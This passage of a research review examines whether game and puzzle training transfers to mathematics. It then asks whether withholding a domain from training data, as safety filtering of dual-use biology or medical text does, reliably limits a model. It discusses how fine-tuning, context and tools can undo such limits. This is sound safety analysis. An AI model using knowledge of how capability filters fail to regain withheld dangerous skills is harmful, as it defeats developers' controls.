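On MathVista, the recovered share is 78%. Mathematics training raised scores by only about a point on MathVerse and MathVision, so recovered shares for those tests would mean little. The model's 3.8% on Geometry3K after mathematics training is hard to believe as a measure of geometry, since it scored 45.6% before that training. It probably gave its answers in a form that the grader couldn't parse. The paper's claim that training on games beats mathematics training by 28.7 points on geometry depends on that 3.8% score.

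The gain on MMMU is also uncertain. Training on Rotation alone left the score at 54.1%, training on Snake alone raised it to 55.8%, and training on both raised it to 58.0%. The two games may complement each other, but the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs.

Xie and colleagues say that the model saw no worked solutions or equations during this training. However, the prompts contained hints written by GPT-4o. The Snake prompt included an instruction to calculate Manhattan distances, which count the horizontal and vertical steps between two points on a grid. Some Rotation prompts included a worked example with a rotation matrix. Training on Snake raised the mathematics average from 47.7% to 49.4% with the hints, but only to 48.0% without them. The hints made less difference for Rotation, where the average reached 49.3% with them and 48.9% without them.

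One result suggests that the content of the games matters. On MathVerse, the Snake-trained model did better on questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and the Rotation-trained model did better on angles and lengths. These differences match what each game requires, but they come from comparing only two trained models.

### Four puzzles and no mathematics

The most detailed study of transfer from puzzles to mathematics is *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, by Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026). They took OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had learned mathematics in earlier training but had never gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it on only four kinds of logic puzzle. One was Bridges, in which the player connects islands with the right number of bridges.

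Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no correct answers to reward. The team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on correct puzzle solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model. They then ran two versions of reinforcement learning on puzzles, one plain and one with a bonus for unusual solutions.

Their main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. They measured both ordinary accuracy (pass@1) and pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

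| Training stage | OlymMATH-Hard: pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard: pass@32 | AIME25: pass@1 | AIME25: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzles | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| Supervised | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Supervised, then plain reinforcement | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement with bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

*Percentages reported by Maniparambil and colleagues. AIME25 is a mathematics competition.*

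Of the 20-point rise from 16% to 36%, supervised training contributed 7 points and reinforcement learning with the bonus contributed 13. On AIME25, nearly all of the improvement came from supervised training.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's accuracy on OlymMATH-Hard, which stayed at about 3%. Out of 3,200 attempts, 86 were correct after supervised training, 91 after plain reinforcement learning and 104 after reinforcement learning with the bonus. The number of problems solved at least once was 23, 29 and 36, respectively.

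#### The proposed change in reasoning

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a small classifier to divide each answer into steps of nine types, such as computing, checking, hypothesising and backtracking. Before puzzle training, answers to OlymMATH-Hard problems averaged 2.8 steps and almost never included a hypothesis or a change of course. After supervised training, they averaged 19.6 steps, including two hypotheses.

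Plain reinforcement learning then made the model pursue one approach for longer. The longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking grew from an average of 3.2 steps to 6.6, while hypotheses fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once a model is good at the training puzzles, its first approach usually works, so trying alternatives rarely earns extra reward. On hard mathematics the first approach often fails, and the model is now less likely to try another.

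The bonus is meant to preserve that habit. For each correct answer, the method finds the 100 tokens that were least expected according to a frozen copy of the supervised model, and averages how surprising they were. If that average is s, then

bonus = 0.1 × (s − mean s) / standard deviation of s

where the mean and standard deviation cover the correct answers to the same puzzle. The bonus stays between −0.2 and 0.2, while a correct answer earns about 1, and wrong answers get no bonus. Training therefore favours unusual solutions only if they work. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level and hypotheses recovered to about 60% of theirs.

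A problem on minimizing an algebraic expression illustrates the difference. The plain model derived a lower bound of 480, found that the expression could not reach it, and answered 480 anyway. The model trained with the bonus first assumed all three variables were equal, which gave 784. It then found that this was not a minimum, dropped the assumption and reached the correct answer of about 482.

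Such recoveries account for few of the successes, however. The bonus-trained model made 24 correct attempts on the 16 problems that only it solved, and only three of these attempts contained the sequences of steps that the team used to identify recovery. The sequences may still help, since they were more common in correct attempts (3 of 24) than in failed ones (8 of 488).

The advantage of the bonus is uncertain too. The bonus-trained model solved 16 problems that the plain model missed, while the plain model solved nine that the bonus-trained model missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The team also reported results from the checkpoint that did best at mathematics, and choosing a checkpoint this way tends to overstate a gain.

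Some of the paper's figures conflict. It reports that after the full training the model solved 29 new problems and failed 5 it had solved before, a net gain of 24, but the rise in pass@32 from 16% to 36% is a gain of 20. Another table lists no correct attempts by the untrained model, although a pass@32 of 16% requires at least 16. The baseline is therefore less certain than the later scores.

### Other games and puzzles

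In *REASONING GYM*, training a 3-billion-parameter model on freshly generated games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score more, to 52.9%. Game training also raised scores by 13.1 points on a group of pattern and spatial tasks and by 6 points on geometry, but lowered them by 2.2 points on abstract grid puzzles.

The model learned much less about games. In a separate experiment, training on a set of games raised its score on a held-out game from 0% to only 3.3%. Algebra training also helped little with games, raising scores by 0.8 points. If the model had learned a general skill at games and applied it to algebra, it should have improved more at games. These results are easier to explain if training on games made the model better at using algebra it already knew.

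In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, zebra puzzles and knights and knaves. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. Most of that rise came from three small tests.

| Test | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| Gaokao2024 | 91 | 33.0 | 47.3 |
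| Minerva-MATH | 272 | 26.5 | 24.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 92.3 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

*Percentages reported by Wong and colleagues. The numbers of problems are the usual sizes of these tests, and the scores are consistent with them.*

If every problem counts equally, accuracy rises from 65.7% to 66.3%. The entire gain on AIME24 is two more correct answers. Wong and colleagues report that gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty and that the hardest problems showed little change or a slight loss. The gains on OlymMATH-Hard, which seem to contradict this, came mainly from allowing 32 attempts.

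Games also differ from most puzzles in having an opponent. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base through self-play at noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The reward depended partly on winning and partly on GPT-4's judgement of how abstract the reasoning was and whether it developed over the course of the game. Writing "enumerate cases" or calculating an expected value would score higher for abstraction than writing "King beats Queen".

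The model's score rose from 10% to 20% on AIME24 (three more problems), from 3.3% to 13.3% on AIME25 (three more) and from 50% to 60% on AMC23 (four more). Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 10 points. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL, an earlier method that rewards only the result of the game, the AMC23 score fell to 45%. This suggests that GPT-4's judgements, which favour the kind of reasoning used in mathematics, contributed to the gain, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of games.

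### Rival explanations

Game training may only bring out mathematical ability that the model already had from pretraining. Xie and colleagues found direct evidence of this: with enough attempts at each MathVista problem, the model without game training solved more of them than the game-trained one. Feng and colleagues' single-game experiments also suggest this. Noughts and crosses, poker and negotiation have little in common, yet training on any one of them gave a MATH500 score between 73.6% and 76.6%.

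Maniparambil and colleagues accept that their puzzles added no mathematical content. They argue that the model became better at searching and checking, and that the rise in pass@32 shows it can solve problems it couldn't before. As with the BoxNet result, though, pass@32 may have risen only because the model became more likely to find solutions it already found occasionally. A stronger test would give the model hundreds or thousands of attempts before any puzzle training. Testing whether games can teach mathematical reasoning from scratch would require a model whose pretraining contained no mathematics.

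Longer answers are another possible cause. In the puzzle study, supervised training increased the number of steps per answer about sevenfold. The team did not compare this with fine-tuning on equally long solutions from another domain, so the benefit may have come from DeepSeek Reasoner's lengthy reasoning rather than from puzzles. Li, Kong and colleagues' distillation experiments make this plausible, since their students learned the teacher's way of reasoning largely regardless of the problems used. Length is less likely to explain the effect of the novelty bonus, because the model trained with it solved more problems than the plain model while writing shorter runs of computing and checking.

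In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the hints, the images and the request to name losing moves all lengthened answers and raised scores. The researchers interpret the extra length as a sign of better thinking, but they didn't test whether simply making the untrained model write more would also raise scores.

Learning the answer format explains less in that study. When Xie and colleagues assigned the correct moves at random, the mathematics average after training was 47.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 47.7%, so practice at producing answers in the required form was evidently not enough. None of the other four studies describes a random-reward or format-only run among its main experiments. *REASONING GYM* left the format reward out of its test scores, but a model can still gain accuracy by learning to put its answer in the right place.

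Format is a particular concern with Feng and colleagues' results because Qwen3-4B-Base had not learned to follow instructions. They also trained the instruct version, which should have had less trouble with format, but they compared the result only with SPIRAL, not with the same model before game training. It's therefore unclear whether the games helped the instruct version at all.

Memorised test problems can't explain all the gains. The algebra problems in *REASONING GYM* were newly generated, so the model could not have seen those exact problems. Maniparambil and colleagues also used OMEGA, a synthetic mathematics benchmark, and found that supervised puzzle training raised pass@32 by 12 points on two of its three parts. Plain reinforcement learning then left the score on one of those parts unchanged and lowered the other by a point, so the 6-point gain it brought on OlymMATH-Hard may not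 be typical. Contamination remains possible for older tests such as MATH500 and AIME24, which Feng and colleagues relied on. Wu and colleagues found that a related Qwen model could recite much of MATH500.

| Study | Main controls | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Random labels; supervised training; text-only games; many attempts by the untrained model | Answer length; contamination |
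| Maniparambil and colleagues | Matched runs with and without the bonus; synthetic mathematics problems; up to 32 attempts | Equally long solutions from another domain; random or format-only rewards |
| *REASONING GYM* | Newly generated problems; several training domains | Random or format-only rewards; answer length; many attempts |
| Wong and colleagues | A separate run for each puzzle | Random or format-only rewards; answer length; contamination |
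| Feng and colleagues | A separate run for each game; comparison with an outcome-only method | GPT-4's judgements without games; random rewards; answer length; contamination |

*Controls described in each study's main experiments.*

Elicitation fits the most evidence. It explains why unrelated games give similar gains and why mathematics scores can improve more than game scores. It also fits a comparison in *REASONING GYM*, where training on the same kinds of mathematics task raised a Qwen model's MATH score by 9.7 points but a Llama model's by only 1.1, although the two started within 4 points of each other.

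### Frontier models on unfamiliar games

Frontier models have recently become much better at games designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, people can solve every game. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, the foundation recorded a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

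On 3 September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the foundation uses this one to compare models from different companies. On the same day, the score rose to 99.9% because of a different harness, which included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

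These scores show that a model can do well on games most people would also find unfamiliar, but they don't measure transfer. Measuring transfer would require comparing the model with a copy trained the same way except for one source domain, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison. Comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-6 Astra doesn't isolate the effect of one domain, because the models come from different companies and differ in far more than one kind of training data.

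The scored games are not public, so the models probably didn't train on them. But the companies don't disclose their full training data, which could include thousands of similar games with hidden rules. In that case, a high score might mostly reflect generalisation within one domain, as when Cobbe and colleagues' agents solved new CoinRun levels after training on thousands of others. If the training data contained nothing similar, the same score would be strong evidence of transfer from other domains.

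## Whether the limits of the training data are limits of competence

High scores on unfamiliar games leave open how far a model's competence extends beyond its training data. That question matters for an argument that a developer could confine a planning system by choosing what it learns from:

1. A system needs a world model to plan.
2. A general learning procedure gets its world model from data.
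3. The system can therefore plan well only in domains that its data covers.
4. A developer can therefore keep the system from planning in a domain by leaving that domain out of the data.

Positive transfer casts doubt on the claim that a system needs data from a domain to plan in it. The claim about developers also depends on a sharp data boundary, meaning that competence drops steeply at the edge of what the data covers. If competence declines gradually instead, a system with no data about shipping may still be able to plan shipments, though badly.

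A small drop in prediction accuracy can cause a large drop in planning success. Suppose a system correctly predicts the result of each step 99% of the time in a familiar domain and 90% of the time in an unfamiliar one, and a single wrong prediction ruins the plan. A 20-step plan then succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20) in the familiar domain and 12% of the time (0.9^20) in the unfamiliar one. But a system that can observe the result of each step and replan avoids much of this loss, and its observations are new data about the unfamiliar domain.

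### General learning and general competence

In a talk at EA Global (2018), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute distinguished general learning from universal competence. A system might be able to learn any task without already being able to do them all. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that researchers have usually pictured advanced AI as a single rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes picturing it instead as a collection of AI services that perform different tasks. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he treats research and development as more tasks to automate, and equates general intelligence with the automated development of new services.

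On this view, training data limits what each service can do, but the collection can grow to include a service for any domain with available data. Leaving data out of one service's training would limit that service but not the process that creates new ones.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. He argues that developers can make a system skilled at a task by using enough training data. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the system could handle a task its data didn't cover.

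Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from AI, expects general methods to work far beyond their training data. One of his examples is human evolution, which shaped the brain for problems such as making stone tools and dealing with other people. People later used the same kind of brain to build rockets that reached the moon. But the engineers had studied physics for years, so the example is better evidence for a general ability to learn than for competence without data.

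### Models trained without a domain

To test directly whether a model's competence is limited to the domains in its training data, researchers can remove a domain from that data. Most of these experiments come from AI safety research and aim to keep models from learning things that people could misuse.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents related to dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase by dropping any that contained at least two terms from a blocklist.

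When the models had to rate each possible answer without being given the alternatives, those trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on questions about the removed material. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but that format is a less reliable test of knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test. Filtering had only minor effects on scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense, including high-school and college biology.

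Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed either whole documents or only the medical tokens, which a classifier identified. With token filtering, the largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its score in biology, a closely related field, fell slightly, and its scores in other sciences and in non-science subjects did not change.

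Rathi and Radford measured the loss in medicine by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, it would need about one thirtieth of the filtered model's computing power with document filtering, and less than one 7,000th with the stronger kind of token filtering. The second figure is uncertain because it seems to require extending the trend below the smallest model they trained. They describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in computing power, or a factor of 100.

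Protein models show more clearly how much a model can learn from the data left after filtering. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein, from the rest of the sequence. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). Removing viral proteins changed the models' error on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats (a unit of prediction error), so the models seem to have learned little about other proteins from viral ones.

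Some learning carried over from non-viral to viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, going from the smallest to the largest model raised the rank correlation by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when they were filtered out. The filtered models therefore got 36% of the improvement (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The filter left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so some of the transfer may have been between similar proteins.

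The loss was also uneven within the removed domain, which an average over all viral proteins hides. One family of viruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's added error in filling in viral sequences, while some other families showed almost no loss in mutation prediction. The unfiltered model was best at the family with the largest loss, so it had more skill to lose there.

Researchers also tested how easily the models could regain what filtering had removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of related text and report that the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models until they matched the unfiltered ones, and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance, but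 found that the share needed increased with model size.

The last two results may be compatible. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so fine-tuning's share of training could fall even if the amount of fine-tuning rose. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, so any increase in fine-tuning also increased its share.

| Study | Largest model | Removed domain | Loss in that domain | Loss elsewhere | After retraining |
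|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | Chance level when rating answers separately | Minor | Substantial resistance after 0.055% as many tokens as in pretraining |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Near chance on two exam sets | Slight in biology, none further away | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Correlation for mutations down by 0.124 | Almost none | Nearly full recovery with at most 0.4% as many tokens |

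*Model sizes in parameters. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the studies' token counts.*

### What the rest of the data teaches

Test scores alone don't show how close a filtered model is to acquiring the missing skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this in chess, among other domains. They trained models on records of games to predict the next move. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check, meaning their king is under attack and their next move must end the attack. Marosi and Antal kept these positions in the text but removed some or all of the replies from the training loss, so the models read those replies without being trained to predict them.

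They then compared models with the same background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld moves. For each model they calculated the odds that it would choose a legal escape over a move that leaves the king under attack. If f is the share of replies that stayed in the training loss, the predicted odds are

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) comes from a model that trained on all the replies and odds(0) from one that trained on none. To apply this across many positions, they write the ratio odds(0) / odds(1) as τ / (1 + τ). The number τ, which they call corpus support, measures what the rest of the data contributes compared with the skill's own examples.

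Corpus support fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015. The odds for a model with no training on replies to check therefore fell from about 13% of the fully trained model's odds to between 1% and 2%. The rest of the data still helped, but the skill's own examples helped more and more by comparison. This fits the finding by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues that filtering harms larger models more.

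Over the same period, the number of tokens needed to learn the missing skill fell. When Marosi and Antal put the replies back, the most advanced version of each model needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that an untrained model would need to reach the same level. Counting the 50 preparatory training steps, which contained none of the returned replies, raises the figure to 3.1–7.5%.

A control experiment shows that training on the rest of chess prepared the models for this skill in particular. Marosi and Antal scrambled the replies with a fixed rule, so that each correct move became a different move. Untrained models learned the real and scrambled versions equally fast, but models that had trained on the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled version as the real one.

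A filter can therefore leave a wider gap in a more advanced model and still be easier to undo. The test score alone does not show this. Among models that scored near the bottom, ranking pairs by test score correctly predicted which model would learn the skill faster 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A measure based on general progress was right 85% of the time.

O'Brien and colleagues' stronger result may partly reflect how short the fine-tuning was. Marosi and Antal point out that it used 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, while in their own work they continued training one 7-billion-parameter model for up to 13% of its original token count. But withholding data does more than hide a skill, since chess models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

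Developers may be able to make a model's competence end more sharply where its training data ends. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medicine from the training data and interleaved normal training with steps that made the model worse at medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. Stronger suppression trades off against performance on the data that developers want to keep.

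### Facts

The boundary should be sharpest for facts that can't be inferred from anything else, such as those in Barnett's encyclopedia of invented people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for such precise knowledge because it comes from few documents. They expect filtering to work less well for broad tendencies such as toxic language.

Training data often contains indirect evidence of facts it never states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models could infer a missing fact from hints spread over many training documents. In one of its five tasks, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer other questions about it. In another, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. They did this without examples in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning.

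The Paris result shows that removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. But the model had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to infer which city the documents described. If its training had contained nothing about Paris, it would have learned much less from the same hints.

Marosi and Antal withheld real facts, the capitals of countries, from the training loss of 7-billion-parameter models. Once the facts were back in the loss, the most advanced models reached the target level with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that new models needed. A list that paired countries with the wrong capitals took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the real one. The models must already have connected many countries with their capitals. This is unsurprising, because the capitals remained in their input, and the method only masked mentions within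 128 tokens after the country's name.

A cutoff date is another kind of limit on training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In the models from *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which also have historical cutoffs, error similarly starts to rise around the cutoff date and stays higher afterwards.

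Some of the gradual rise may come from later text that slipped through the filter, since the pre-1931 model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. But a gradual rise would be likely even with perfect filtering, because the world of 1935 had much more in common with that of 1930 than the world of 1960 did.

Competence also depends on how often something appears in the data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examined models that learn from images and text, and found that performance on a concept rises roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency in pretraining:

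accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

If b is 5 points, for example, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 5 points, but the same gain starting from 100,000 examples takes 900,000 more. Concepts that never appeared in the data scored significantly lower on average than those that did.

This is good evidence that competence follows data, but it suggests a gradual decline more than a sharp cutoff, because models score lower on rare concepts without failing on them completely. It also compares different concepts, and common ones may be easier to recognise for other reasons, so it doesn't establish how much worse a model would get at one concept if developers removed its examples.

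### Procedures

A procedure, such as answering a check or writing a program, has parts that a model may learn from different data. The chess models had learned some of these parts but not others. A 64-million-parameter model that had never trained on replies to check put about half of its probability on illegal moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. But among legal moves, its top choice matched the human player's move in 64% of positions, against 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

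The model had learned which moves are good but not that a check restricts which moves are legal. Teaching it this rule took little data. After training on 0.9% of the tokens that an untrained model needs, it had shifted a third of the probability away from moves that ignore the check, and its ranking of the legal replies had not changed.

Marosi and Antal also trained models on games in which no check occurred, so the models had not even read a reply to one. When choosing among the legal replies to a check, these models picked the human player's move in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models with full training. A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, only one of which was legal in the first position and only the other in the second. The largest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, against at least 93%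 for fully trained models. It had clearly inferred much, but not all, of what there was to learn about king safety from games without checks.

Replying to check took more than one skill, and practice with one type of check did not always help with another. Knight checks can't be blocked, so a player has to move the king or capture the knight. Training on 3,072 replies to knight checks raised the probability of a legal move in new knight checks from 57% to 90%. In positions where the only legal reply was to block, the probability fell from 39% to 35%.

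In a larger example, Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the Rust functions this model wrote, 18% compiled, meaning that they were valid enough to turn into a program that can run, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After the filtered model had trained on unfiltered data for 13% of its training tokens, 37% of its functions compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. A function that compiles may still not do what it should, and the filtered model still had the remaining Rust documents, so this shows a partial loss of a procedure and a fairly quick recovery.

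Other procedures seem to depend more on their own data. In the reinforcement learning experiments, logic puzzles improved little unless training included some.

Even within one procedure, a model's competence may vary with how common the material is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that language models will be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even on tasks with exactly one correct answer, such as forming an acronym. It also predicts a smaller effect from the probability of the question. If these predictions hold, a model could follow a procedure on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones, so its competence would not end at a single point. This reasoning applies most clearly to models trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers even when they are unlikely, which might weaken the effect.

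### Learning from context and from tools

A model can also learn from material in its prompt. If it can do this well, its training data limits only what it knows before it reads the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by asking models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the biology filtered out of their training data. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the models able to read and use them. However, the team designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the passage, so the test measured the ability to look up an answer. Making a plan from unfamiliar material would be much harder.

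Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, did stop models from using the passage. A developer who wants to limit what a system can do with a search tool therefore needs something besides data filtering.

Levine and colleagues set a harder test by asking models trained on pre-1931 text to write Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. The prompt contained a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, and larger ones did slowly but steadily better. All of them still did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web.

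All the correct solutions were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most impressive one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues see this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but arithmetic and codes existed before 1931, so the model could have combined a familiar idea with a format it copied from the prompt.

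The limit of this kind of learning seems to be gradual, but these models reached it early. One of them could extend an example by a small step but could not write a program of any length. The 13-billion-parameter model performed similarly to its modern counterpart on tests of language understanding and numeracy, which pre-1931 text covers well.

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering will work less well as models become more capable. Such models might learn a removed subject from the few documents that slip past the filter, or from examples they find with a search tool. Rathi and Radford could not test this because their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and current frontier models are much better at learning from their prompts.

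### Who draws the boundary

In all of these experiments, researchers first decide what belongs to each domain, and the data doesn't come divided that way. A different division can change the result, as with the disputed definition of code.

Some apparent transfer from outside a domain may come from closely related material that falls just outside the domain's definition. In chess, a player who isn't in check still can't make a move that exposes the king. Marosi and Antal's models trained on positions where this rule ruled out a move, even when replies to check were missing. Removing those positions as well cut corpus support by 63%, while removing randomly chosen groups of positions cut it by 33% or 19%. If the researchers had defined the domain as king safety instead of replies to check, they would have found less transfer into it.

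Conversely, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that changing the mix of other data can make a small model lose a rare grammatical rule, even though every example of that rule remains in the training data. The model had only 11.5 million parameters and trained on artificial text, so this may not happen in larger ones.

Test data collected after a model's pretraining doesn't necessarily come from a new domain. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) discusses TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained largely on Wikipedia page views. TimesFM had a modest advantage in forecasting Wikipedia traffic, even on data from after its pretraining ended, but no such advantage elsewhere. The results support, but don't prove, the paper's hypothesis that the advantage came from familiarity with that kind of data.

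Another problem is that filters identify text about a subject rather than text that teaches it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some tokens may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine. They also cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from small amounts of it in English documents. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added a few more errors.

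One response is to do some of the sorting during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses methods that steer what a model learns about a subject into a set of parameters that developers can later remove. Part of what the model learns from mislabeled examples can still end up in those parameters.

There is some evidence that the labels correspond to a real division. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as unfiltered models could, although they had not learned to predict medical text. But they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models had mainly learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, in which case the filter had created the division the models detected.

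The measured losses are still valid despite the objection about labels, since a filter removes a definite set of documents whatever anyone calls it. The objection matters more when inferring what a model can plan from what its training data covers. A plan to move goods between cities draws on geography, arithmetic, prices and the habits of drivers, and a developer who removes every document about shipping still leaves information on all of these in the training data.
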